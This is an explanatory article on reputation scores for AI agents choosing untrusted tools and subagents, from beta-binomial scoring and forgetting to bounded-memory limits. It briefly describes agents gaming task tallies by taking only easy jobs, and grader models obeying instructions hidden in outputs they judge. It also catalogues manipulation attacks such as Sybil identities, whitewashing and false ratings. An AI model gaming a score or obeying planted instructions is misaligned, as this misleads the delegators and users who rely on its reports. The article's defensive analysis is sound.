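# Reputation scores with little memory for ranking untrusted AI tools and subagents

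## Why agents rank tools and subagents they cannot trust

A reputation system turns reports of how people or programs behaved in the past into scores that strangers can check before dealing with them. Auction sites and file-sharing networks were early users. AI agents now have a similar problem, because they often need tools or services run by unknown parties with whom they have no experience. The simplest system stores two numbers for each party, its reported successes and its reported failures, and ranks the parties by a score that combines the two.

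An agent here is a large language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to query a database or run a calculation. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format. Under the MCP specification, a language model can discover and call tools automatically, so the model may choose between two similar tools without human oversight. A subagent is another agent that takes over part of a task from the orchestrator, the agent in charge. The provider is whoever supplies the tool, service or subagent.

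A company that runs both the orchestrator and the subagent can inspect and repair the subagent. Reid and colleagues contrast this with open environments, where agents work over public infrastructure without a central authority, and a company that deploys an agent has little control over the other agents its agent meets.

Agents find providers through registries, which are searchable catalogues. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* describes one as an open catalogue of publicly available MCP servers. To list a server there, a publisher must prove control of a name, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. According to Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and leave user ratings to marketplaces that build on the catalogue. Code signing doesn't measure quality either.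 A valid signature ties a file to the holder of a key and rules out later tampering, but a bad converter can also have a valid signature. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) says such mechanisms establish who operates a service, "not how well it performs".

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an agent has to turn 40 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, and a registry lists four conversion tools from publishers it has never dealt with. Tool A has 180 reported successes and 20 failures, tool B has 45 and 5, tool C has 3 and 0, and tool D has no reports. Ranked by share of successes, C comes first with 100 per cent, A and B tie at 90, and D has no score. Three reports are weak evidence for ranking C first. Most scoring rules correct for this with a prior, a set of starting counts that keeps a tool's score near a neutral value when it has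 few reports. Suppose the agent chooses A.

The agent runs the conversion and then checks the outcome, meaning whether this use succeeded or failed. The verifier is whatever does the checking, which may be a test, a model or a person. A simple test confirms that the file opens and has 40 rows. A better one adds up the items on each invoice and compares the sum with the printed total. Neither test catches a misread supplier name. That takes a person with the scans, who costs far more than the conversion did. If the sums don't match the printed totals on six invoices, the agent becomes a rater and reports a failure. The system then raises A's failure counter from 20 to 21, and the next agent to look sees a success share of 89.6 per cent instead of 90.

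Chard and colleagues built a system called Cairn around this loop, and they separate the outcome, which is what happened, from the rating, which is only a report of it. The agent would have reported a success in good faith if it had used the weak test, and in bad faith if A's publisher had been running it. In both cases, the success counter would have risen by one.

### What a single score leaves out

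*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, contains the most general proposal for reputation in AI delegation. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular job, so an agent with a good reputation can still fall short when the stakes are high. The score also affects how the delegator treats an agent after choosing it. Agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while more trust lets the delegator monitor and verify less.

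That saving is in tension with the loop. If delegators check the best-rated providers least, those providers will have the fewest verified outcomes, and one that turned bad after a good start would keep its high score longer.

Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can easily game a tally of completed tasks by accepting only simple ones. Besides a record of outcomes, they suggest signed credentials in which other agents vouch for specific skills, and scores for how an agent worked, such as how clear its reasoning was. They have not tested these design ideas in experiments.

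*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, such as debugging or security auditing. Each card gives more weight to outcomes that passed a stricter check. In the paper's example, agent α has completed 500 debugging jobs with 92 per cent success under automated tests, plus 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging jobs with 88 per cent success and 30 security audits with 85 per cent success, and human experts reviewed the audits. For a new job auditing a program that handles $10 million, the security cards favour β, although a single overall score would probably favour α.

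Choosing β looks right, but splitting the records by task and verification strength has drawbacks. Chishti and colleagues treat β's security record as less uncertain because experts checked it, yet its 30 audits leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, compared with two or three for α's 500 debugging jobs. The split also means that, with five kinds of task and three strengths of verification, each provider needs 30 counters instead of two, and for most providers most of them would stay near zero. Nobody has yet tested the Chishti proposal, or the DeepMind one, against agents trying to beat it.

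### Why keep only a few counters

Bounded memory means a fixed, small amount of storage per provider, however many outcomes raters report. *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a 2007 tutorial by Jøsang, describes the usual method, in which the system keeps a running total for each rating level and adds each new rating to the matching total. The alternative is an event log that keeps every report. Each event in AgentReputation would have seven fields, including the task, the verification method, the time and any later dispute.

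Saving storage space is by itself a weaker reason to use counters than it sounds. Cairn's live log held 933 events on 218 tools and data sources when Chard and colleagues tested its search function. Even a million one-kilobyte reports a day would add only one gigabyte, which an ordinary database can easily store. Storage matters more on a public blockchain, where many machines hold a copy of every entry and the writer pays a fee for each. Chishti and colleagues name on-chain storage limits as an obstacle to collecting detailed evidence, and would store the bulky material elsewhere, with only a cryptographic fingerprint on the chain.

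Another limit is the context window, the amount of text that a language model can take in at once. Eight numbers describe the four converters. The 253 reports behind those numbers, at a hundred words each, would run to some 25,000 words, and an agent that consulted them before every choice would have to fit them into its context each time. For this reason, Cairn's command-line wrappers show the agent only a line or two of each exchange. Counters are also quick to use, since an update takes one addition and a lookup takes little more than one division. They also reveal less private information than full reports. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegators may need anonymised attestations in place of raw activity logs where a task touches private data, and a reader can't work out from a failure count of 21 whose invoices went wrong.

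Ease of audit is a reason both for and against scores with little memory. Jøsang calls eBay's original score, positive ratings minus negative ones, primitive, but notes that anyone can understand it. Anyone can also redo the subtraction, but nobody can check where the counts came from. Suppose 60 of tool A's 180 reported successes came from one liar. With a log, the operator can delete them, leaving A with 120 successes in 140, or 86 per cent. With only counters, the operator can't identify and remove the 60 false reports unless someone kept the receipts.

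The counts also omit the order of events. Over 200 jobs, a tool that steadily fails one job in ten has the same two counts as a tool that worked 180 times and then failed 20 times in a row, but only the first is worth using. Designers address this with forgetting, which shrinks old counts so that recent outcomes weigh more, but this leaves less evidence in the score.

Cairn keeps a pair of numbers per entity for quick lookups and a full log that the operator can replay to reproduce any score exactly. An agent that reads only the score still depends on how good those two numbers are.

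### How providers and raters cheat

Six kinds of manipulation recur throughout the literature.

- Sybil identities are many accounts that one party secretly controls.
- Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.
- On-off behaviour is behaving well to earn a score and then exploiting it, possibly in cycles.
- False praise is an untrue positive report for oneself or an ally.
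- False blame is an untrue negative report against a rival.
- Collusion is coordination between several parties to mislead the system, for example by praising one another.

Names for attacks on reputation systems vary. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls false praise "ballot stuffing" and false blame "bad-mouthing". *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) uses "on-off" for an adversary who alternates positive and negative feedback to avoid suspicion, while most authors use it for a provider whose service is good and then bad.

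The attacks work best together. The publisher of tool D could open 50 Sybil accounts, file 50 false successes and overtake A, then serve bad conversions until the failures pile up, and whitewash by returning under a new identity. The difficulty of this attack depends mainly on how hard it is to get new identities. Making them harder to get deters the attacker, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that where they are easy to get, the system has to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones, until they have earned trust.

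Limited memory can help a whitewasher. In *ReDS* (2012), a design for peer-to-peer networks, each machine remembers the scores of peers that have left, so that they cannot reset their records by leaving and rejoining. But it keeps these scores only "up to a memory limit". Once the store is full, the machine has to delete some records, and a peer whose bad record is deleted can rejoin with a clean record under the same name.

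### From auction sites to agent registries

Most of these ideas took shape around 2000. Buyers on eBay needed to judge sellers they would never meet, and users of file-sharing networks such as Gnutella needed to know which machines served genuine files rather than viruses. Jøsang uses the term "soft security" for a community pooling its experience to protect users from whoever offers a resource. Passwords and access controls, by contrast, protect the resource from outsiders. Most two-counter scores descend directly from the beta reputation system, which dates from 2002.

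From the start, reputation systems had trouble getting people to submit ratings. Jøsang observes that a rating benefits others but not the rater, although in one study of eBay 60.7 per cent of buyers and 51.7 per cent of sellers left one. Chard and colleagues say that reputation systems for web services remained prototypes because they lacked raters. Agents may remove this obstacle. Cairn includes a small program that monitors an agent's tool calls and has a cheap language model rate them, so reports accumulate without anyone deciding to write one.

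Automation also helps cheats, because software can now create, run and coordinate their multiple identities (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, *Tempting the Agent*, 2026). Ranking untrusted tools and subagents became a practical problem once agents could find and pay one another. The payment protocol x402 launched in May 2025, and the contracts of ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries with a built-in feedback record, have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

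### What each kind of evidence can show

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can work honestly or cheat once and restart from a penalised position. Cheating is profitable when the immediate gain exceeds the future earnings it destroys plus the cost of starting again. Like any mathematical result, this holds for every case that meets its assumptions, including auction sites. Whether cheating is profitable on a particular registry depends on the cost of starting again there and how strongly customers respond to scores, and the model provides neither.

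In a simulation with scripted agents, the experimenter sets each provider's true success rate and can therefore measure how far the scores stray from it. Chard and colleagues scripted six behaviours, including an agent that answers correctly for a fixed number of rounds and wrongly from then on. Such simulations are a good way to find out which known attacks break a scoring rule, and at what scale, but they are poorly suited to finding new attacks because the agents do only what they are programmed to do.

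In experiments with language-model agents, a real model acts as the chooser, the rater or the verifier. These experiments can reveal behavior that nobody scripted, such as a model obeying an instruction hidden in the output it is grading. Because of this risk, Chard and colleagues gave any attempt to plant such an instruction the lowest possible rating. However, the findings are specific to the models, prompts and tasks tested, and a newer model may behave differently.

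Field measurement examines what people and agents have done in a working registry. The main example, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), studies deployed ERC-8004 registries. According to AgentValve's summary of the findings, the feedback records in these registries rarely include declared evidence that any interaction took place. Researchers can use such data to determine how much feedback exists, which accounts wrote it and how cheaply someone could fake it. They can seldom tell which providers did good work, because that requires independently checking the original outcomes.

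## How a score is computed from two counters

Let s and f be the numbers of successes and failures that raters have reported for a provider. A score computed from these counters should estimate p, the provider's true success rate, which nobody can observe directly.

The examples from here on use four new providers. Provider A has 9 successes and 1 failure, B has 90 and 15, C has no record, and D has 2 successes and no failures. The raw fraction s/(s + f) puts D first with 100 per cent, then A with 90 and B with 85.7, and gives no value for C. As with the converters in the introduction, the provider with the shortest record ranks first. Subtracting failures from successes is no better, because it rewards volume. In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller (2009) gives the example of an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings that ranks above one with 600 and 400, although the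 second has a higher share of positive ratings.

### The beta-binomial score

Suppose that every use of a provider succeeds with the same probability p, independently of all other uses. A particular sequence of s successes and f failures then has the probability

p^s × (1 − p)^f

Before any reports arrive, the system needs a prior, which here is a curve showing how plausible each value of p is. The convenient choice is a beta distribution, whose height at p is proportional to

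p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The two positive numbers a and b set its shape. With a = b = 1 the curve is flat, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, and the result is proportional to

p^(a + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + f − 1)

This is another beta curve, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. Each new report therefore adds one to either s or f. As long as the assumptions hold, these two counters contain all the information about p in the history, so a full log would not improve the estimate. The assumptions fail when a provider's quality changes or when raters lie.

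The mean of a beta distribution is a/(a + b). With the flat prior, the score is therefore

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

This gives B 91/107 = 0.850, A 10/12 = 0.833, D 3/4 = 0.75 and C 1/2. B now comes first and D third.

The curve also has a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is:

(s + 1)(f + 1) / [(s + f + 2)² (s + f + 3)]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.03 for B, 0.10 for A, 0.19 for D and 0.29 for C. A and B have almost the same mean, but A's true rate could easily be 0.10 higher or lower than its score.

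Replacing the raw fraction with the posterior mean is a form of shrinkage, which pulls a score towards a neutral value when there are few reports. With n = s + f reports, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the raw fraction, with weight n/(n + 2), and 1/2, with weight 2/(n + 2). The raw fraction gets a weight of 50 per cent for D, which has a perfect record, and 98 per cent for B.

### How much depends on the prior

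B's lead over A and D comes from the prior as much as from the data. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (2007), write the score in a more general form. With K for the weight of the prior and g for the success rate it assumes, the score is

(s + K × g)/(n + K)

The flat prior has K = 2 and g = 0.5. Jøsang and Haller suggest setting g instead to the average score of the whole community, so that a newcomer starts as a typical member. If that average is 0.85, D scores 0.925, A 0.892, B 0.857 and C 0.85. This restores the order of the raw fractions, but a provider that nobody has used scores less than 0.01 below a provider with 90 successes.

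Both priors are defensible. If most tools in a registry work, 0.85 is a better guess than 0.5 for an unknown tool, at least while publishers cannot freely create new identities. If they can, a high starting score rewards whitewashing, in which a publisher replaces a badly rated identity with a new one. Jøsang and Haller mention lowering the base rate for newcomers as an option.

A larger K makes the score change more slowly. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a store of notes shared by a company's coding agents, where each note has a trust score from 0 to 10. Agent feedback contributes up to four of the ten points, using g = 0.5 and K = 10. Human feedback contributes up to two, with K = 3, so a human vote changes its part of the score faster. A new note with a working example and a list of caveats starts at 7.0, and three positive votes from agents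 and one from a human raise it only to 7.71. With K = 10, our four providers would score 0.83 (B), 0.70 (A), 0.58 (D) and 0.50 (C).

The prior can also use information about the particular provider. *RATED* (2026), a method for ranking tools by how reliably they run, bases a new tool's prior on its catalogue entry, including how closely the tool's name matches its description. This gives the system some initial evidence, but a publisher normally writes both the name and the description and so can make them match. RATED also needs far more memory than two counters, because it stores a square matrix for every tool so that the score can vary with the query.

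### Ranking by the mean, a lower bound or a random draw

There are several ways to rank providers from their posterior curves. Three common rules use the same two counters but treat newcomers very differently. In the table, the lower bound is the value that p exceeds with 95 per cent probability under the flat prior. The last column shows how often Thompson sampling would choose each provider.

| Provider | Successes / failures | Raw fraction | Posterior mean | Lower bound | Thompson sampling |
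|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 1 | 90% | 0.833 | 0.64 | 35% |
| B | 90 / 15 | 85.7% | 0.850 | 0.79 | 28% |
| C | 0 / 0 | none | 0.500 | 0.05 | 9% |
| D | 2 / 0 | 100% | 0.750 | 0.37 | 28% |

An agent that always takes the highest posterior mean would choose B and keep choosing it unless B's score fell below A's. It would never try C while any other provider scored above 0.5. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls this the greedy rule and shows how it can keep choosing a worse option. Its simulation has 10,000 runs of 1,000 choices each, among three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst option happens to succeed on its first two trials, its score rises above the 0.5 of the two untried options. Further use then moves that score towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the greedy rule may never try the better options.

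Ranking by a lower bound is more cautious. Miller (2012) shows in *Bayesian Average Ratings* that if ranking an item too high is L times as bad as ranking it too low, the best value to sort by is the lower bound with 1/(1 + L) of the posterior probability below it. He suggests L = 5, which gives B 0.82, A 0.73, D 0.55 and C 0.17. The 95 per cent bound in the table corresponds to L = 19. His earlier article used the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that needs no prior, and gave unrated items a score of zero. All three versions rank these four providers in the order B, A, D, C.

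Ranking by a lower bound puts newcomers at the bottom because little is known about them, even though the prior isn't weighted against them. A provider without a record needs 12 successes in a row to overtake B under the 95 per cent bound, but only five under the posterior mean. A publisher faking its own record would have to invent the same number of successes, so the bound more than doubles its work. The bound also makes it harder for an honest newcomer to rise, because it can't collect 12 successes if every agent picks from the top of the list.

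In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, the agent draws one random value from each provider's posterior curve for each job and picks the provider with the highest draw. Each provider then receives jobs in proportion to the probability that it is the best of the four, given the reports so far. A gets the most jobs, although B has the higher mean. B's draws nearly all fall between 0.79 and 0.90, while A's range from 0.64 to 0.97, so A often beats B by a wide margin and often loses to it.

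Thompson sampling directs its experiments to options that could still prove to be the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, two options have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had two successes in five trials. Thompson sampling gives the third option 18 per cent of the next choices and the second practically none, because the second is almost certainly worse than the first. A rule that experiments by picking options at random would try the second as often as the third.

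Thompson sampling has two drawbacks. The agent whose job goes to C bears the whole risk of the experiment, while everybody who reads the counters shares the benefit. The newcomers' share of the jobs also grows with their number. If a publisher registered ten empty identities in place of C, together they would receive 58 per cent of the jobs. Thompson sampling therefore suits low-stakes, reversible jobs in a registry where new identities cost something. When the score is used only to estimate quality, the random draw just adds noise. For this reason, *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the mean, (1 + S)/(2 + N), instead of a draw to measure how well a model in training handles a given prompt, with S successes in N attempts.

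Another way to treat newcomers is to limit what they may do. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. An agent with fewer than a minimum number of interactions gets the smallest possible vote, and its contributions go into a sandbox for closer inspection. For tools, the equivalent would be to send C a few jobs that are easy to check.

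### Weighting and forgetting in the Beta Reputation System

The mathematics so far is standard statistics. Jøsang and Ismail turned it into a reputation system for online trade in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) and added parts that most later designs reuse.

The first addition is partial and weighted feedback. Buyers are usually only partly satisfied, so a rater reports an amount of satisfaction and an amount of dissatisfaction, and the system adds each amount to the matching counter. The sum of the two amounts is the weight of the report. A half-satisfactory job with a weight of 1 adds 0.5 to each counter. Jøsang and Ismail suggest tying the weight to the value of the transaction, so that a provider cannot build a strong score from many trivial jobs. Raters who find a pair of numbers confusing can instead give one value v between −1 and 1. With weight w, the success counter rises by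 w(1 + v)/2 and the failure counter by w(1 − v)/2.

They also discount each report by the reputation of the rater. If a rater's own record is S successes and F failures, its report of one success raises the provider's counter by

2S / [3(F + 2) + 2S]

A rater with three successes and no failures adds 0.5. One with three of each adds 0.29, and one with no record adds nothing. New raters therefore have no influence, whether they are Sybil accounts or honest. If everyone started from zero, no report would ever count, so the operator has to give some raters an initial reputation. Discounting also uses a party's record as a provider to judge its honesty as a rater, but the publisher of an excellent tool may still lie about a rival's tool. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that participants could not change identity and left that problem open.

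Their remedy for changing behaviour is forgetting. Before adding a new report, the system multiplies both counters by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

new s = λ × old s + reported success

new f = λ × old f + reported failure

Reports keep their full weight over time if λ = 1, while only the last report counts if λ = 0. This form doesn't need a list of past events because the decayed counters already include their effects.

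The sum s + f is now the effective sample size, the number of outcomes that the counters still represent. With λ = 0.98, the latest report counts 1, the one before it 0.98, the one before that 0.98², and so on, so s + f can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. A provider with a million successes therefore has the same evidence behind its score as one with a few hundred, and even a flawless provider can't score above 51/52, or about 0.98. With λ = 0.9, the cap is 10 outcomes and the highest score is about 0.92.

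The two tools in the introduction each had 180 successes and 20 failures, so without forgetting, both score 0.896. With forgetting at λ = 0.98, the tool that failed one job in ten throughout scores about 0.88, and the tool that failed all of its last 20 jobs scores 0.66.

A lower factor makes the score react faster but also makes it noisier. Jøsang and Ismail used a test sequence of 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the posterior mean would fall below 0.5 only at the 26th bad report, one more than the sequence contains. It falls below 0.5 at the 17th with λ = 0.98 and at the 7th with λ = 0.9. But with λ = 0.9, a single failure also lowers the score of a provider with a long flawless record from 0.92 to 0.83, even if the failure was bad luck.

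No single factor suits every provider. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) combined forgetting with Thompson sampling and varied the factor in simulations of 5,000 steps. When success rates drifted, the loss from poor choices changed smoothly with the factor. When the rates jumped abruptly, the loss was greatest at 0.95, which was unexpected because 0.95 forgets faster than a factor of 1 (no forgetting).

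The factor's effect also depends on how often it is applied. Jøsang and Ismail apply it once per report, so an idle provider keeps its score forever, while a burst of reports reduces the weight of older ones. At λ = 0.98, about 34 false reports are enough to halve the weight of all earlier reports. Jøsang and Haller apply it once per period, which makes the cap grow with the number of reports in each period. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, apply it once per game in a series of negotiations between language-model agents. After each game, every agent counts its counterparts' good and bad moves, and the system scales these counts so that a long game doesn't outweigh a short one. If each game's counts add up to one, a factor of 0.9 keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12.

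### Cairn's scoring rule

Cairn, a current reputation service from Chard and colleagues, combines all these parts in one rule. A rater gives a score r from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight w of up to 1. Using the tool directly merits a weight of 1, and only inspecting it merits 0.5. Cairn keeps two parameters for each entity, α and β, which both start at 1.

When a rating arrives, Cairn first lets the old evidence decay according to the time t, in days, since the last update:

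α = 1 + (old α − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

β = 1 + (old β − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

The evidence loses half its weight every three days, while the starting values of 1 stay intact. Cairn then adds w × r to α and w × (1 − r) to β. When an agent asks for the score, Cairn applies the decay up to that moment and computes four numbers:

- the mean, α/(α + β)
- the effective sample size, n = (α − 1) + (β − 1)
- the confidence, c = n/(n + 3)
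- the composite, c × mean + (1 − c)/2

Agents see the composite score and the confidence. The composite shrinks the evidence twice, through the prior inside the mean and again through c. If every rating were brand new, B would score 0.84, A 0.76, D 0.60 and C 0.50.

Suppose an entity with no record receives one rating of 0 at full weight. Then α = 1 and β = 2, so the mean is 1/3. With n = 1 the confidence is 1/4, and the composite is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.458. One hostile rater can therefore lower a newcomer's score by only about 0.04, and one friendly rater can raise it by the same amount. Several raters, or one rater with several identities, can move the score further.

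The three-day half-life limits how high a tool with few ratings can score. Suppose a flawless tool receives one perfect rating a day. A day's decay leaves 79.4 per cent of the evidence, so the effective sample size levels off at 4.85 just after each rating and 3.85 just before the next. The composite then moves between 0.72 and 0.68 and never goes higher. A tool that fails one job in five but collects ten ratings a day would outrank it, averaging about 0.77.

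An agent can see the difference by checking the confidence figure. When Cairn recommends entities for a task, it leaves out those with a confidence below 0.3, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 1.3. A flawless tool with one full-weight rating a week reaches a confidence of at most 0.29, so it would never be recommended. Even B, with 105 fresh ratings, would drop off the list after 19 days without a new rating.

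Bad records fade just as quickly. Twenty consecutive ratings of 0 push a new tool down to about 0.10, but after 15 days without ratings it is back at 0.48, even under the same name. Cairn would not recommend the tool then, because its confidence has fallen to 0.17, but an agent that asks for this tool and reads only the composite can't distinguish it from a harmless new one. Chard and colleagues have a good reason to make old evidence expire for services that change weekly, but three days looks too short for a stable file converter.

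Johnson's protocol instead shrinks all of α and β, including their starting values, by the same proportion during idle time. The effective sample size falls but the mean doesn't change, so an idle agent with a score of 0.85 keeps it. However, the prior disappears along with the evidence. At Johnson's simulated rate of 1 per cent per round, α and β for a provider like B would add up to only 1 after about 470 idle rounds. A single failure would then cut its score from 0.85 to 0.43.

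Cairn's constant of 3 is a design choice. Chard and colleagues used 5 when they tested the rule against scripted attackers. The larger constant shrinks scores more, so the figures from those tests don't apply exactly to the deployed service.

### Graded ratings and simple averages

Two counters can hold graded ratings if each rating is split between them, as in Cairn. *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (2025) does the same in its beta score, adding a review value R to one parameter and 1 − R to the other. The split loses the shape of the ratings. Ten average ratings give the same counts as five of the worst and five of the best, although an agent may want to avoid a tool that fails badly half the time. Jøsang and Haller keep one counter for each rating level instead. The Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the beta distribution to more than two outcomes,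 then gives each level its own probability. With k levels, a count R for one of them and n ratings in total, that level's probability is

(R + 2/k)/(n + 2)

On a five-level scale, ten middle ratings give the middle level a probability of 0.87, while the polarised record gives the lowest and highest levels 0.45 each. The prior's total weight stays at 2 because a flat prior, with a weight of 1 per level, would outweigh the data on a scale with many levels. With 100 levels, a level that received all of the first 100 ratings would still have a probability of only about one half. If the system reduces the levels to a single average for ranking, the difference between the two records disappears again, since both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking by a lower bound preserves some of the difference. The formula in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, which subtracts a multiple of the standard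 deviation from the average, gives ten three-star ratings a score of 2.66 and the polarised record 2.25. A five-level scale needs five counters per provider rather than two.

A plain average of graded ratings needs only a running total and a count, and it has the same weakness as the raw fraction, because one perfect rating gives a perfect score. An exponential moving average needs a single number. Sarker and colleagues use one where a language model judges each counterpart's conduct with a score z between 0 and 1:

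new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × z

Over a long history this behaves like the raw fraction from two decayed counters, but early on it responds much more slowly. With λ = 0.98 and a start at 0.5, provider A's nine successes and one failure would bring it only to about 0.57, compared with a posterior mean of 0.83, because the arbitrary starting value still has 82 per cent of the weight. A moving average also doesn't record how many reports it is based on. An agent that sees 0.57 can't tell whether the provider is new and promising or has failed nearly half of its last thousand jobs, and it can't compute a lower bound or a Thompson draw. Storing the count of reports as well would fix that. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both long-term and recent quality for each agent in a group that debates a shared question, and also checks the current answer before letting the agent's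 history influence the result.

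## Mathematical limits on accuracy with little memory

The counters in the previous section can grow for as long as reports keep arriving. With bounded memory they can't, and mathematicians have studied how much this reduces accuracy. They model a provider's whole record as one of S possible states, which takes log₂(S) bits to store, so 8 bits allow 256 states. When an outcome arrives, a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the outcome, and another fixed rule assigns a score to each state. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys what such finite-state machines can do. The results assume honest reports and a success rate p that never changes, so they describe a best case.

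Two ordinary counters fit this definition. If together they record at most n outcomes, they have (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 possible states, or about n²/2. A limit of 100 outcomes gives 5,151 states, which take 13 bits. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2020) shows that the number of states must grow with n² under any encoding, even if the only question is whether the share of successes passes some threshold. The record has to keep track of both the successes and the total number of outcomes.

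Suppose the counters stop when they are full. For a provider with p = 0.8, the typical error (the standard deviation) of the success share after 100 outcomes is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. Since the number of outcomes counted, n, is only about √(2S), the squared error falls in proportion to 1/√S. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2024), in *Memory Complexity of Estimating Entropy and Mutual Information*, use stopping at full counters as an example of a natural method that wastes memory.

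Approximate counting makes the counters smaller but doesn't solve the problem. In a Morris counter, each new event raises the state from s to s + 1 with probability 2^(−s), so the state grows roughly with the logarithm of the count. A count of a million fits in about 5 bits instead of 20, but the recovered count can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If a provider has 180 successes and 20 failures, reading the 20 as 40 raises its estimated failure rate from 10 to 18 per cent.

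### Estimating a success rate

A better machine, which Samaniego published in 1973, stores a single number k between 1 and S.

- After a success, k rises by one with probability (S − k)/(S − 1) and otherwise stays the same.
- After a failure, k falls by one with probability (k − 1)/(S − 1) and otherwise stays the same.
- The score is (k − 1)/(S − 1).

With S = 101, state 81 stands for a score of 0.80. From there, a success moves the record up with probability 0.2 and a failure moves it down with probability 0.8. If the provider's true rate is 0.8, upward and downward moves each happen on 16 per cent of jobs, so the record hovers around that state.

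To see how large the error is, imagine a box with S − 1 slots, each holding one past outcome. Every new outcome overwrites a randomly chosen slot. If k − 1 slots hold successes, a new success raises that number only when it overwrites a failure, which has probability (S − k)/(S − 1). A new failure lowers it only when it overwrites a success, which has probability (k − 1)/(S − 1). These are the machine's own rules, so k − 1 behaves like the number of successes in the box, although the machine never stores the box. Once new outcomes have overwritten every slot, the box holds S − 1 independent outcomes. The squared error of the score is therefore that of S − 1 samples:

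p(1 − p)/(S − 1)

For p = 0.8 and S = 101, the typical error is again 0.04. It remains 0.04 even after a million outcomes, because new evidence keeps displacing old evidence. If two tools with true rates of 0.80 and 0.85 had such records, the worse tool would have the higher score about 15 per cent of the time.

The machine gets this accuracy from 7 bits, while the two counters needed 13, but it starts slowly. On average, its score moves like an exponential moving average with λ = 0.99. For a provider that succeeds 80% of the time, a score starting at 0.5 reaches only 0.53 after ten outcomes and 0.69 after a hundred. The beta-binomial score is already 0.75 after eight successes in ten. Berg and colleagues (2024) prove that, at the least favourable success rate, the machine takes between (S − 1) ln(S − 1) and 4S log₂(S) outcomes to settle. With 101 states, that is between 460 and about 2,700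 outcomes, more verified outcomes than most tools in a registry will ever have.

Leighton and Rivest proved in 1986 that no machine can do much better in the long run. For any machine with S states, with or without random moves, there is a success rate p at which the squared error is at least a constant times 1/S. According to Berg and colleagues' survey, the proof uses the fact that each state's long-run probability is a ratio of polynomials in p and 1 − p of degree S − 1 with no negative coefficients. Such functions can't change sharply enough to follow p closely over its whole range.

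This limit arises because a single success or failure carries little information, not because scores are rounded. With 101 evenly spaced scores, one of them always lies within 0.005 of the true value, yet the machine's typical error is eight times as large. If the outcomes were instead measurements with normally distributed noise, a machine could ignore all but the most extreme ones, which are very informative, and bring its error arbitrarily close to the rounding error.

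The limit is mild when memory is measured in bits, because halving the error takes four times as many states, which is only two more bits. A typical error of 0.01 at p = 0.8 takes 1,601 states, or 11 bits, and counters in an ordinary database have 32 or 64 bits. The same accuracy also takes 1,600 verified outcomes, which are much harder to obtain than 11 bits of storage. For a registry with ordinary storage, memory per provider therefore hardly ever limits the accuracy of a score.

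Because Samaniego's machine makes random moves, two operators who feed it the same log can end up with different scores, which makes the scores harder to audit. Leighton and Rivest built a deterministic version that extracts its random draws from the outcomes. This multiplies the number of states by a factor of order log S and raises the squared error to the order of (log S)/S. They conjectured that no deterministic machine could do better.

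*Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2022) disproved the conjecture with a machine that reaches 1/S. The machine divides its states into about √S groups, and all states in a group give the same score. Within a group, the record changes with each outcome until a long run of successes moves it to the next group up or a long run of failures moves it to the next group down. The required run lengths vary by group so that the record drifts towards the group whose score is closest to p. The proof shows how the error shrinks as S grows, but it doesn't show that the machine would be competitive at 100 states.

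### Telling a good provider from a bad one

An agent may only need to know whether a provider is good enough. Suppose a tool succeeds either 90 or 80 per cent of the time, both are equally likely beforehand, and the machine has to say which. Hellman and Cover found the exact limit in 1970. With p for the higher rate and q for the lower one, the long-run probability of a wrong answer is at least

1/(1 + γ^((S − 1)/2)), where γ = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))

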